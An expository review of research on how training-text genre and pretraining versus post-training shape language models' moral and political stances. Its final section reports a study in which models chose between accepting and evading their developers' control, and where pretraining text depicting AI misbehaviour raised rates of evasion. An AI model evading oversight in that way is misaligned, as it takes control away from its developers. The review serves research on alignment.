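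Fiction may also exaggerate differences between people. *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (2026) compares Americans' answers to World Values Survey statements, such as "men make better political leaders than women do", with answers that language models simulated for characters in films of the same period, 1990 to 2019. The characters' answers differ more sharply by gender than those of real people. Some of the difference could come from the models' own stereotypes, but writers also have a reason to exaggerate, because scenes without disagreement are usually dull.

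## Does the genre of training text change a model's moral stance?

Encyclopedias, news reports, company pages and novels treat moral judgements differently, so a model trained mainly on one of these genres might take different moral positions from a model trained mainly on another. Most research on this compares the opinions in a corpus with those of a model trained on it. A few experiments provide stronger evidence by changing the training text and measuring the effect on the model, but they usually change the text's opinions or topics as well as its genre.

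### Political opinions in corpora and models

The most thorough comparison covers political opinions, which overlap with moral ones. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three families of open models with largely separate training data. The September 2026 version sampled roughly 145,000 to 475,000 English documents from each of six training sets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two mid-sized language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

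| Training set | Stage | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Mid-training | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | Pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
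| Preferences (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every set. The post-training sets contain less political text than the others, but that text is more one-sided. About 95% of documents in the four earlier-stage sets are labeled neutral, which covers sports reports and programming questions as well as balanced political writing.

Labeling errors probably don't explain why left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. On news articles rated by human experts, the classifier correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it may undercount left-leaning documents.

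Ceron and colleagues also searched for pages from 94 large American news sites in the three sets that record web addresses. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80–86% of the matching pages. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left, so the result would be almost the same if every outlet supplied the same number of pages. The check therefore mostly reflects which sites Americans visit.

The outlet figures are more useful for a question about genre. Pages from these 94 sites can account for at most about a fifth of the politically slanted documents in Dolma 3 and 2–3% of those in Dolmino 3, yet left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by a similar ratio in both. Unless many of Dolmino 3's pages have lost their web addresses, most of its slant must come from sources other than large news sites.

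To measure the models' own opinions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement is that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, combined each wording with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. From these answers, they scored each model between −1 (consistent opposition) and 1 (consistent support) on eight policy issues, such as environmental protection, migration and the welfare state.

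They scored the training data on the same issues. GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, judged whether each political document supported or opposed a policy. If $s$ documents support it and $o$ oppose it, the corpus has the score

$$S = \frac{s-o}{s+o}$$

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59. On migration, 234 documents supported restrictions and 280 opposed them, for a score of −0.09.

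Across the eight issues, the correlation between the models' scores and those of their training data averaged 0.88. It ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for versions of OLMo 3 and was 0.88 for Falcon2. Pythia's was 0.66, which is not statistically significant, and Ceron and colleagues attribute this to the many invalid answers it gave. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the assistants made from it, though less consistently.

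The average correlation of 0.88 is high, but each correlation comes from eight points, and five of the seven pairings of model and data involve OLMo 3. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal" and say that changing the data might not shift a model's opinions in proportion.

### Why the correlation can't identify a genre

A more serious problem is that a model matching one of the four pretraining and mid-training sets will match all of them. In the study's figures, the sets' scores correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997.

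For Falcon2 this is a matter of arithmetic. Let $r_{mA}$ be the correlation between a model and the corpus it trained on, and $r_{AB}$ the correlation between that corpus and another one. The model's correlation with the other corpus must lie in the range

$$r_{mA}\,r_{AB} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{mA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

The correlation is 0.88 between Falcon2 and RefinedWeb and 0.997 between RefinedWeb and the Pile, so the correlation between Falcon2 and the Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91. Falcon2's opinions therefore match the Pile, which its developers didn't use, about as well as they match RefinedWeb. The correlation can't show which corpus produced a model's opinions, let alone which genre within that corpus did.

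The Pile and RefinedWeb are politically similar, even though The Pile combines web pages with books, academic papers, Wikipedia and other chosen sources, while RefinedWeb contains only web pages. If the mix of genres strongly affected the political opinions in a corpus, these two would probably differ more. Ceron and colleagues conclude that developers' filtering choices have little effect on a corpus's broad political direction. The strength of opinion does vary. For instance, The Pile and RefinedWeb both differ significantly from OLMo 3's data on international cooperation and free markets.

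This is only weak evidence against an effect of genre, because Ceron and colleagues didn't sort their documents by register. Few academic papers take a side on migration, so most of the political opinion in both corpora may come from the same kinds of web page. Running WebOrganizer's classifier on the political documents would show whether blogs, news reports and encyclopedia articles have different scores on the same issue. If they do, a researcher could check which genre's scores are closest to the model's, although a close match would still be only a correlation.

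Topic also complicates such comparisons. In Dolmino 3 and the Pile, a topic about animals, meat and farming in California was among the 20 most common in left-leaning documents but not in right-leaning ones. Much of the political text about farm animals in those corpora may therefore be left-leaning, whatever its genre.

Tracing a model's answer back to particular documents doesn't settle whether their genre affected its moral stance. *One Model, Many Morals* searched OLMo 2's training data for phrases from the model's moral answers and found few matches, mostly in the model's explanations rather than its final decisions. The paper warns that matches with text from the later training stages may show how a model learned to express moral reasoning, while its moral knowledge came from elsewhere. A genre could likewise supply the phrasing of an answer without affecting whether the model calls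 something wrong.

### The Moral Choice Machine

Some older research compared genres directly. In 2019, Sophie Jentzsch and colleagues introduced the Moral Choice Machine, which scores how acceptable an action is according to a model's training text. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to news, books from different centuries, and religious and constitutional texts. This work is now mainly of historical interest because its small models represent sentences as vectors and can't hold a conversation.

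The method compares a question with two opposite answers. If $\mathbf{q}$ is the vector for the question, $\mathbf{a}$ the vector for "yes" and $\mathbf{b}$ the vector for "no", the score is the difference between two cosine similarities:

$$\text{score} = \cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{q}) - \cos(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{q})$$

For the action "harm people", one question is "Is it okay to harm people?", with the answers "Yes, it is" and "No, it is not". If the question's similarity were 0.40 to the first answer and 0.46 to the second (invented figures), the score would be the difference, −0.06, which counts against harming people. The method averages this score with those from nine other questions, including "Should I harm people?" and "Is it polite to harm people?". The real average was −0.058, one of the lowest for any action tested. "Greet my friend" had the highest, 0.036.

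Schramowski and colleagues compared sources by further training copies of the same sentence model, each on a different collection of text, and ranking well over a hundred actions by each copy's scores. The table gives some of the ranks, where 1 is the most acceptable.

| Action | Reuters news, 2008–09 | Religious texts and constitutions | Books, 1510–1699 | Books, 1800–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to church | 27 | 11 | 110 | 57 |
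| Love my parents | 70 | 35 | 18 | 44 |
| Divorce my wife | 125 | 96 | 47 | 123 |
| Kill time | 1 | 16 | 63 | 24 |
| Be moral | 53 | 121 | 19 | 113 |
| Kill people | 84 | 67 | 75 | 122 |

Some of these differences are unsurprising. Going to church ranks higher after training on religious texts than on news, and loving one's parents ranks higher after training on books than on news. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that a retrained model reflects the values in its source text.

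Other results make this hard to believe. After training on scripture and constitutions, the model ranked "be moral" 54 places below "kill people". After training on books from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, it put "torture my friend" among its three most acceptable actions. The model also had to rank actions that its new training text never mentioned, such as "travel to Germany", which it ranked second after training on scripture and constitutions.

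The sources also differ in size and period. The religious and constitutional collection has about 168,000 sentences, while the nineteenth-century books have 231 million. Period seems to matter as much as genre. Between Reuters news from 1996–97 and Reuters news from 2008–09, "kill time" rose from 76th place to 1st and "trust humans" from 92nd to 13th. Rankings can shift this much within one genre, so a similar gap between news and books is no evidence that genre has an effect.

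The score may measure pleasantness rather than morality. For 100 verbs, it correlated at 0.73 with a simple measure of whether a verb occurs in similar contexts to pleasant words such as "rainbow" and "vacation". Using a better sentence model, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.88 in *BERT has a Moral Compass* and took this as a sign of more accurate moral values. But it could equally mean that the better model detects pleasantness more accurately.

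An example in the 2020 paper supports this suspicion. Adding kind adjectives to "harm people" steadily raised its score, until harming "good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored as acceptable. On the same scale, eating meat and being vegetarian both scored as wrong, and eating animal products scored as worse than killing people.

### Further training on news and Reddit

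An experiment that changes a model's training text avoids some of these problems. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six text collections of similar size. Three came from news and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. The "centrist" Reddit collection came from forums that aren't about politics. The researchers also removed posts that a classifier identified as hateful, so that any effect would come from fairly ordinary political text.

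They measured each model's position with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". The test gives a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the researchers gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities it assigned to words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and another model judged whether the response agreed.

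The models generally moved towards the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift that Feng and colleagues single out came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Training for longer and on more text didn't push the models to the extremes.

The results for RoBERTa also differed by genre. The table shows the average size of the shift on each scale.

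| Further training on | Social score | Economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Reddit text had two and a half times as much effect as news text on social questions, many of which are moral, such as whether parents sometimes have to spank their children. News had more effect on economic questions. Feng and colleagues suggest that topic explains the difference, because news reports often cover the economy while political arguments on Reddit are more often about social issues. If so, the same amount of news about social issues might have moved the social score just as far. Their experiment can't rule this out because each genre kept its own mix of topics.

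Feng and colleagues then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, which requires a judgement about what is offensive. All the versions learned from the same labelled examples, so they differed only in their earlier training. Their performance on hate speech against two groups allows a rough comparison of genre with political leaning:

| Earlier training | Hate speech against Black people | Hate speech against LGBTQ+ people |
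|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.93 | 90.19 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.84 | 89.96 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.81 | 88.91 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.03 | 88.43 |

In these two columns, changing the text's politics within a genre makes a difference of 1.1 to 1.8 points, compared with less than one point for changing the genre but not the politics. This suggests that the opinions in the text mattered more than whether a journalist or a Reddit user wrote it.

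The pattern doesn't hold for every group. The model trained on right-leaning news was the best at detecting hate speech against men, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit was the worst, more than three points behind. All these differences are small, and detecting an insult is different from holding a moral position.

The political compass test is also a weak measure. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics find its scoring unclear and its statements vague, and that it focuses on Western debates. They found the models' answers "moderately stable" across different prompts and paraphrases.

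Training on Chinese state-scripted news made Llama-2-13b more favourable to the government, but this experiment also does not isolate the effect of genre. It compared state news with other Chinese text, and the two differ in the opinions they express as well as in how official they sound.

### A conjecture about old books

Feng and colleagues tested 14 existing models before training any of them further, and found that BERT and its relatives were generally more socially conservative than the GPT models. They suggest that the difference comes from genre, because BookCorpus was an important part of early training data, while later developers relied mostly on web pages, and modern web pages tend to be more liberal than older books.

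This explanation doesn't fit BookCorpus, which consists of recent self-published e-books. Many are romances, which may well express more traditional views of family life than the average web page, but that would be an effect of genre rather than age.

There are other possible explanations. The BERT models fill in blanks while the GPT models write responses, so Feng and colleagues had to question them in different ways. Models of different sizes within the same family also gave noticeably different results, though such models usually share their training data. Feng and colleagues also mention that human feedback may have made the later GPT models more liberal. To test the conjecture, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with BookCorpus and once with web pages in its place.

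### Advocates' edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's neutrality policy lets anyone add a moral subject to an article if reliable sources cover it. Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, has made 125 edits adding facts about animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and public bodies. In 2026 animal advocates tested whether text like this influences a language model.

The researchers paired 36 of the added passages with other passages from the same articles. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as "What is Aldi's animal welfare policy?", and 90 other questions about the same organisations and people, such as how many stores Aldi has. They calculated how training on each passage and each question would adjust Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. A passage counts as influential for a question if training on either one would adjust the model in nearly the same direction.

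For the welfare questions, 68% of the passages ranked in the top five for influence were about welfare, compared with about half for the other questions, as expected by chance. Because the passages came from the same article, the article's popularity or general subject can't explain the difference.

But the result is weak evidence about the model's values, because the method detects passages that are relevant to a question, whichever side they favour. A passage and a question about animal welfare share many words, so training on either one will adjust a model in similar ways. If an egg producers' association had added a paragraph defending battery cages, that paragraph would probably have ranked highly for questions about hens too.

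The researchers also trained a smaller model, with about one billion parameters, on 118 of the welfare passages and 118 ordinary Wikipedia texts. They estimated how removing each text would change the model's predictions. The ten most influential texts for the welfare questions were all advocates' edits, and this held when the researchers shuffled the training order five times. The most consistently influential edits had concrete details, such as the commitment by Olive Garden's owner to stop using eggs from battery cages.

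Finally, they trained two copies of the small model, one on each kind of text, and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average prediction error that training reduces. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on other Wikipedia text |
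|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on welfare passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on other Wikipedia text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each copy became better at predicting the kind of text it had trained on, as would happen with almost any subject. If the researchers tested the models on their training passages, part of the gain is memorisation. A model with low perplexity on welfare text can predict what such text will contain, including which charity criticised which restaurant chain, but it would not necessarily call battery cages wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they measured predictions and not what a chatbot says to its users.

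They also argue that the effect should persist in much larger models, partly because developers repeat Wikipedia two to five times in pretraining. OLMo 2's pretraining mixture, however, includes Wikipedia only once. Both kinds of text in these experiments came from Wikipedia, so the experiments compare subjects within a single genre and can't show whether an encyclopedia influences a model more than a forum does.

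*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) gives moral tests to models that had mid-training on text about compassion for animals, including ANIMA, a test that measures this compassion. Of two versions with different post-training, one scored higher on ANIMA in every language tested, which the paper takes as a sign that mid-training can instil values at some depth. Like the Wikipedia experiments, though, the study varied the content of the training text but not its genre.

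Its other test, MORU, measures moral reasoning under uncertainty. Both versions scored lower in Hindi than in English, which the paper attributes to poor Hindi writing, since their training text was entirely in English. A comparison of genres could mislead in the same way, because a model trained only on forum posts might score badly on a moral test for its poor writing rather than its moral stance.

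### The missing experiment

To test whether genre changes moral stance, a researcher would have to train otherwise identical models on different registers, keep the topics the same, and ask every model the same moral questions. Myntti and colleagues trained models on single registers, but scored them on reasoning and knowledge. It isn't clear whether anyone has published a similar experiment that tests moral stance. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that pretraining data probably shapes models' moral "intuitions" far more than people have recognised, but says that how these inherited biases interact with the make-up of the data at later stages "remains underexplored".

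The easiest first step would be to put moral questions to models trained on a single register, like those of Myntti and colleagues. Any differences in their answers would be hard to attribute to register, because registers also differ in topic. A model trained on company pages, for example, may have seen almost no text about euthanasia.

A better design would start with a few dozen moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to keep hens in cages. Researchers would collect equal amounts of encyclopedic text, news, company text and forum discussion about each question, then train copies of one base model on one genre each, keeping everything else identical. WebOrganizer's labels could help find the text, although its topics are too broad to pick out pages about hens.

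This design would measure the whole effect of genre, including the fact that people on forums express different opinions from companies. It couldn't show whether the form of the writing matters on its own. For that, the researcher also has to control the opinions, for example by making 30% of the text in every genre oppose cages in one set of models and 70% in another. Let $s$ be that share, and let $y$ be how strongly a model trained on genre $g$ condemns cages. A simple model of the results is

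$$y = \mu + \alpha_g + (\beta + \gamma_g)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all genres when opinion in the text is evenly split, and $\alpha_g$ is how far genre $g$ departs from that average. The term $\beta$ is the average effect of changing the opinions, and $\gamma_g$ is how much larger or smaller that effect is in genre $g$. If every $\alpha_g$ and $\gamma_g$ were close to zero, a model would learn nearly the same stance from a forum as from an encyclopedia containing the same opinions.

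Testing four genres at two shares each, with three repetitions, would require 24 models. That is affordable if the models are small and are trained further from an existing base model. But the base model would already have learned about cages from every genre, so training from scratch would be a cleaner test.

The hardest part is matching opinions across genres. A forum post can say that caging hens is wrong, but an encyclopedia article can only report that a charity considers it wrong. The researcher would have to decide whether to count a reported judgement as equal to a direct one or treat the difference as part of genre. Company pages are even harder to match because hardly any egg producer publishes a page against cages, and an invented one would be an odd example of the genre.

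The style of the questions could also determine the result. "Is it wrong to keep hens in cages?" might prompt a model to answer like an encyclopedia, while "honestly, are cages wrong?" might prompt it to answer like a forum post. The researcher should therefore ask each model every question in several styles. For base models, which don't reliably answer questions, the researcher can compare the probabilities of "wrong" and "acceptable" as the next word.

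The scoring should measure which side a model takes separately from how often it takes a side. Suppose that the forum model says cages are wrong in 60 answers out of 100, says they are acceptable in 30, and declines to judge in 10. The encyclopedia model might say they are wrong in 20, say they are acceptable in 10, and only describe the debate in the other 70. Both models condemn cages twice as often as they accept them, so a score based only on direction would show no difference, even though the forum model gives a verdict three times as often.

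## Does the default stance come from pretraining or from later training?

Suppose that forums and encyclopedias do leave different moral stances in a base model. The difference would reach users only if it survived post-training.

One hypothesis is that pretraining sets the default stance and post-training only makes it more consistent. If so, a base model should already show the same leaning as the assistant trained from it, and two base models with different stances should still differ after identical post-training. The other hypothesis is that post-training sets the stance. In that case, a developer could train separate copies of one base model to take opposite stances with little data, and different base models would converge after the same post-training.

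Even if a few thousand examples were enough to train a model to defend battery cages, that wouldn't refute the first hypothesis. Ordinary post-training data may hardly mention hens, so the stance from pretraining could remain.

### Tracking stances through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how models' stances changed during their training as assistants. They started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. For this stage, they compared two popular datasets: WildChat, with about 256,000 training examples from real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, with about 47,000 examples written by an older OpenAI model.

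The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

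On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of the increase came in the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca barely changed neutrality (0.01) but raised support by 0.15, so opposition must have fallen by about 0.16. These shifts match the datasets, since among examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The developers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but the examples also conveyed values.

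Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is the main influence on a model's values. However, they deliberately left pretraining out of the study, so they compare fine-tuning only with the next stage, preference training. Still, each dataset moved Llama and Qwen models in similar directions, as the second hypothesis predicts.

For preference training, they used three algorithms on two common datasets of preferred and rejected answers, and report "minimal to no value drift". Some of their own figures show larger shifts than that. On climate change, one algorithm raised support by 0.27 and another by 0.20, both more than the shift Alpaca produced on immigration. The shifts on abortion were 0.13 or less.

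Preference training may change stances so little because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same side and differ in length, tone or style. In a test of this explanation, a model wrote one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were the preferred ones, an algorithm called DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, barely changed it. Preference training can therefore shift a stance, but only when the data contrast opposing stances and the algorithm lets the model move away from its starting point.

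### Opposite opinions from one base model

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the opinions in the training data. They took American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differ. There were 200 such questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They set some questions aside, reworded each of the others in 25 ways, and built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

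They trained base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both. (GRPO samples several answers from the model and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others.) If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which a model gives the first and the second group's answer, its agreement with the first group is

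$$A = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

After supervised fine-tuning on different mixtures, copies of the same Llama base model scored from 0.00 to 0.99 for agreement with Democrats, where 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups. The fine-tuning took fewer than 5,000 reworded questions, so the prediction that a small amount of training can reverse the default stance holds, at least for multiple-choice answers to questions that the training covered.

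Models also exaggerated the majority in their training data. If 70% of the examples gave one group's answer, the model would typically give that group's answer to more than 70% of the questions it had trained on. On questions held out of training, models shifted in the same direction, but less. The exaggeration was weaker when models reasoned before answering. It could matter for ordinary assistants, since OLMo 3's post-training data are more politically one-sided than its pretraining data.

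Removing a preference was sometimes harder than creating it. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced training set brought every Llama model back to equal agreement. DPO on a balanced set left models close to where they had started, and for some models, no training mixture restored balance in the sequences that included GRPO.

The researchers also tried to reverse models' final preferences by training them further on the other group's answers. Among models that agreed with Democrats after three stages, this changed 28% of the Democratic answers if the first stage had also favoured Democrats, but 83% if it had favoured Republicans. For models trained in two stages, the figures were 26% and 37%. Two models can therefore give the same answers but differ in how easily further training changes them. A stance from pretraining might likewise persist without showing in the assistant's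 answers, but this experiment compared only stages of post-training.

### Why base models are hard to question

Liu and colleagues didn't score the three base models before training them, because each model chose whichever option came first on at least 94.9% of the questions. A model that always picks the first option can score near 0.5 without being neutral.

Questions on web pages aren't always followed by answers, so a base model may continue a question with another question or an advertisement. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question to make an answer more likely, but some of what they measured as a change in values could still be the model learning to answer questions.

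An experiment on animal welfare shows how large this problem can be. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that a base version of Llama 3.1 scored 10.2% on ANIMA, the test of compassion for animals. After ordinary training on example answers, with no special focus on animals, the model scored 17–20%. It had probably learned to produce the kind of considered answer that earns points on the test, rather than become more compassionate.

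Even measures of style depend on how researchers sample a base model's text. Milička and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 continued text with a normal amount of randomness in its word choices, it matched human style very well, but without that randomness it was among the worst models. OLMo 3's base model shows the same political leanings as its assistants but less consistently, and this inconsistency may therefore come from how the model was sampled.

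Comparing the probabilities of single words avoids this problem. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* makes this comparison using prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". The base version of Llama 3.2 ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than Google's Gemma 2 did, while Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "family", higher. The versions trained to follow instructions differed in the same way. This is good evidence that some value differences exist before post-training, although a preference for the word "love" is at most weak evidence of a model's position on a specific moral issue such as caging hens.

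### Voice and stance

An assistant's voice and its stance can have different origins. "I'd never buy eggs from caged hens" and "Battery cages raise significant welfare concerns" are both critical of cages, but only the second sounds like institutional writing.

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on voice. The researchers gave six models the first 500 or so words of thousands of human texts, including news, fiction, blogs and academic writing. Each model wrote the next 500 words, which the researchers compared with the human continuation on 66 features from Biber's work on register. Four were Llama 3 models, two base and two instruction-trained, so the study shows the effect of post-training within one model family.

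The base models used most features about as often as human writers did. The instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, used nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did and present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") 2 to 5 times as often. Simple classifiers could tell the base models' text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with 93–98% for the other models. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

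The dense, noun-heavy style of assistants seems to come mainly from post-training, and it isn't a straightforward copy of institutional prose. Passives that leave out who acted are a standard way to hide responsibility on a company page, but GPT-4o used them at about half the human rate. It also used "tapestry" and "camaraderie" more than 150 times as often as people did, and neither word is common in encyclopedias. Reinhart and colleagues can't tell which part of post-training is responsible because developers don't publish enough detail.

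The test favours base models because pretraining trains them to continue text. A base model that continues a blog post in the same style may still have learned an encyclopedic voice, and post-training may only make that voice the default.

Later studies mostly agree about style. Milička and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 matched human variation best among the models they tested on English. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports less varied grammar and vocabulary in recent instruction-trained models than in older base models, but the models come from different generations, so the decline could have causes other than instruction training.

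The change in voice affects how models express moral views. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone. When models revised human drafts, they cut pronouns by 40–60%, and by 31–56% even when asked for minimal edits. A model that revised the former shed worker's forum post might well keep her conclusion that cages are wrong but delete her reason for it, "I worked a summer in one of those sheds." The study didn't include base models, so it can't show at which stage models learn to make these changes.

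The difference between voice and stance may also explain why preference training can greatly change how an assistant sounds but change its opinions little. If preferred answers differ from rejected ones mainly in style, a model will mostly learn style.

### How the two stages interact

The two hypotheses treat pretraining and post-training as rivals, but the mathematics of preference training combines them. Suppose that a model starts with probability $p_0(y)$ of giving answer $y$, and that training gives this answer a reward $r(y)$. Under the usual method, which penalises departures from the starting model, the ideal result is

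$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For two answers $a$ and $b$, this means

$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(a)-r(b))}$$

Training therefore multiplies the model's starting odds. In an invented example, one model is three times as likely to call battery cages "wrong" as "acceptable", and another is three times as likely to call them "acceptable" as "wrong". If the reward doubles the odds of "wrong", the first model ends at 6 to 1 and the second at 2 to 3, so they still favor different verdicts. If it multiplies the odds by 30, they end at 90 to 1 and 10 to 1, and both usually call cages "wrong". If raters judge only style, both verdicts get the same reward and the odds don't change. Real training only approximates this formula, and the starting model has usually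 been through supervised fine-tuning already.

Pretraining also affects the reward. Developers often calculate it with a reward model, which is a language model further trained to predict people's preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares ten leading reward models and finds the same split as in the underlying models. Those built on Llama favour words about achievement, while those built on Gemma favour words about relationships. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation.

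The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical preference data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. This supports the first hypothesis, since the models still differed after the same training. But Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their pretraining text, so the result can't show that any particular genre caused the gap.

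Pretraining may also affect how far behaviour learned in post-training spreads to other areas. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models trained on an artificial dataset learned bad behaviour in one area and sometimes extended it to others. On the hardest task, the rate of bad behaviour in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of bad examples in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, this share made little difference.

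Language models write many of the examples used in post-training. WildChat and Alpaca both consist of answers by OpenAI models, so a model trained on them learns indirectly from whatever shaped those models. A model can pick up another model's leanings even from examples that don't mention opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite political, educational or religious leanings answer 5,000 questions each from tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Smaller models trained only on these answers came to lean the same way as the model that wrote them. This happened with every dataset and every smaller model tested.

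The human writers and raters that developers employ have also read newspapers, encyclopedias and company pages all their lives, and may prefer answers that sound similar. This is plausible, but the effect of such a preference is hard to separate from the effect of the developers' instructions.

### Developers' written rules

Some developers also train models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe, an AI model gives feedback on answers according to a list of principles. These principles can determine how an assistant handles moral disputes, regardless of the mix of text in its corpus.

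Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant should take an objective point of view by default and fairly describe the significant views on a disputed question, particularly those that reliable sources support. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It should also avoid false balance where the evidence is clear.

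These rules are close to Wikipedia's, so an assistant that answers a question about hens as an encyclopedia would may be doing what its developer asked. But the rules leave the model to judge which questions are contested, which views are significant and which words are loaded. Neither document could cover every topic, and a model's judgement probably depends in part on what is presented as settled in its pretraining text.

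### Changes to pretraining that survived

The most direct test of the first hypothesis is to change the pretraining data, apply identical post-training and see what differences remain. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, though they studied AI systems' own conduct rather than moral questions in general. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most of this text. For two others, they added documents written by language models, equal to about 1% of the data, which showed AI systems behaving well in one case and badly in the other.

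The test described situations in which an AI had to choose between two actions, such as accepting or evading its developers' control. The researchers had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions late in training so that the base models could answer. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action. The extra documents covered situations from the first set of questions but not the second.

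| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions covered (%) | Questions not covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9 | 6 |

All the models then received the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on unchanged data chose the bad action on 34% of the covered questions, and the model trained on text about good behaviour did so on 9%. This 25-point gap remained after post-training far more extensive than in most academic experiments.

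The documents about bad behaviour had no such lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the bad action less often than the model trained on unchanged data. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has clearly learned it. Post-training can evidently reverse the effect of pretraining text as well as weaken it.

The effect may also have lasted because the safety examples in post-training mostly covered people misusing a model, while the test covered deception and the pursuit of power. The extra documents included research papers, news articles and science fiction, but the experiment didn't compare these genres.

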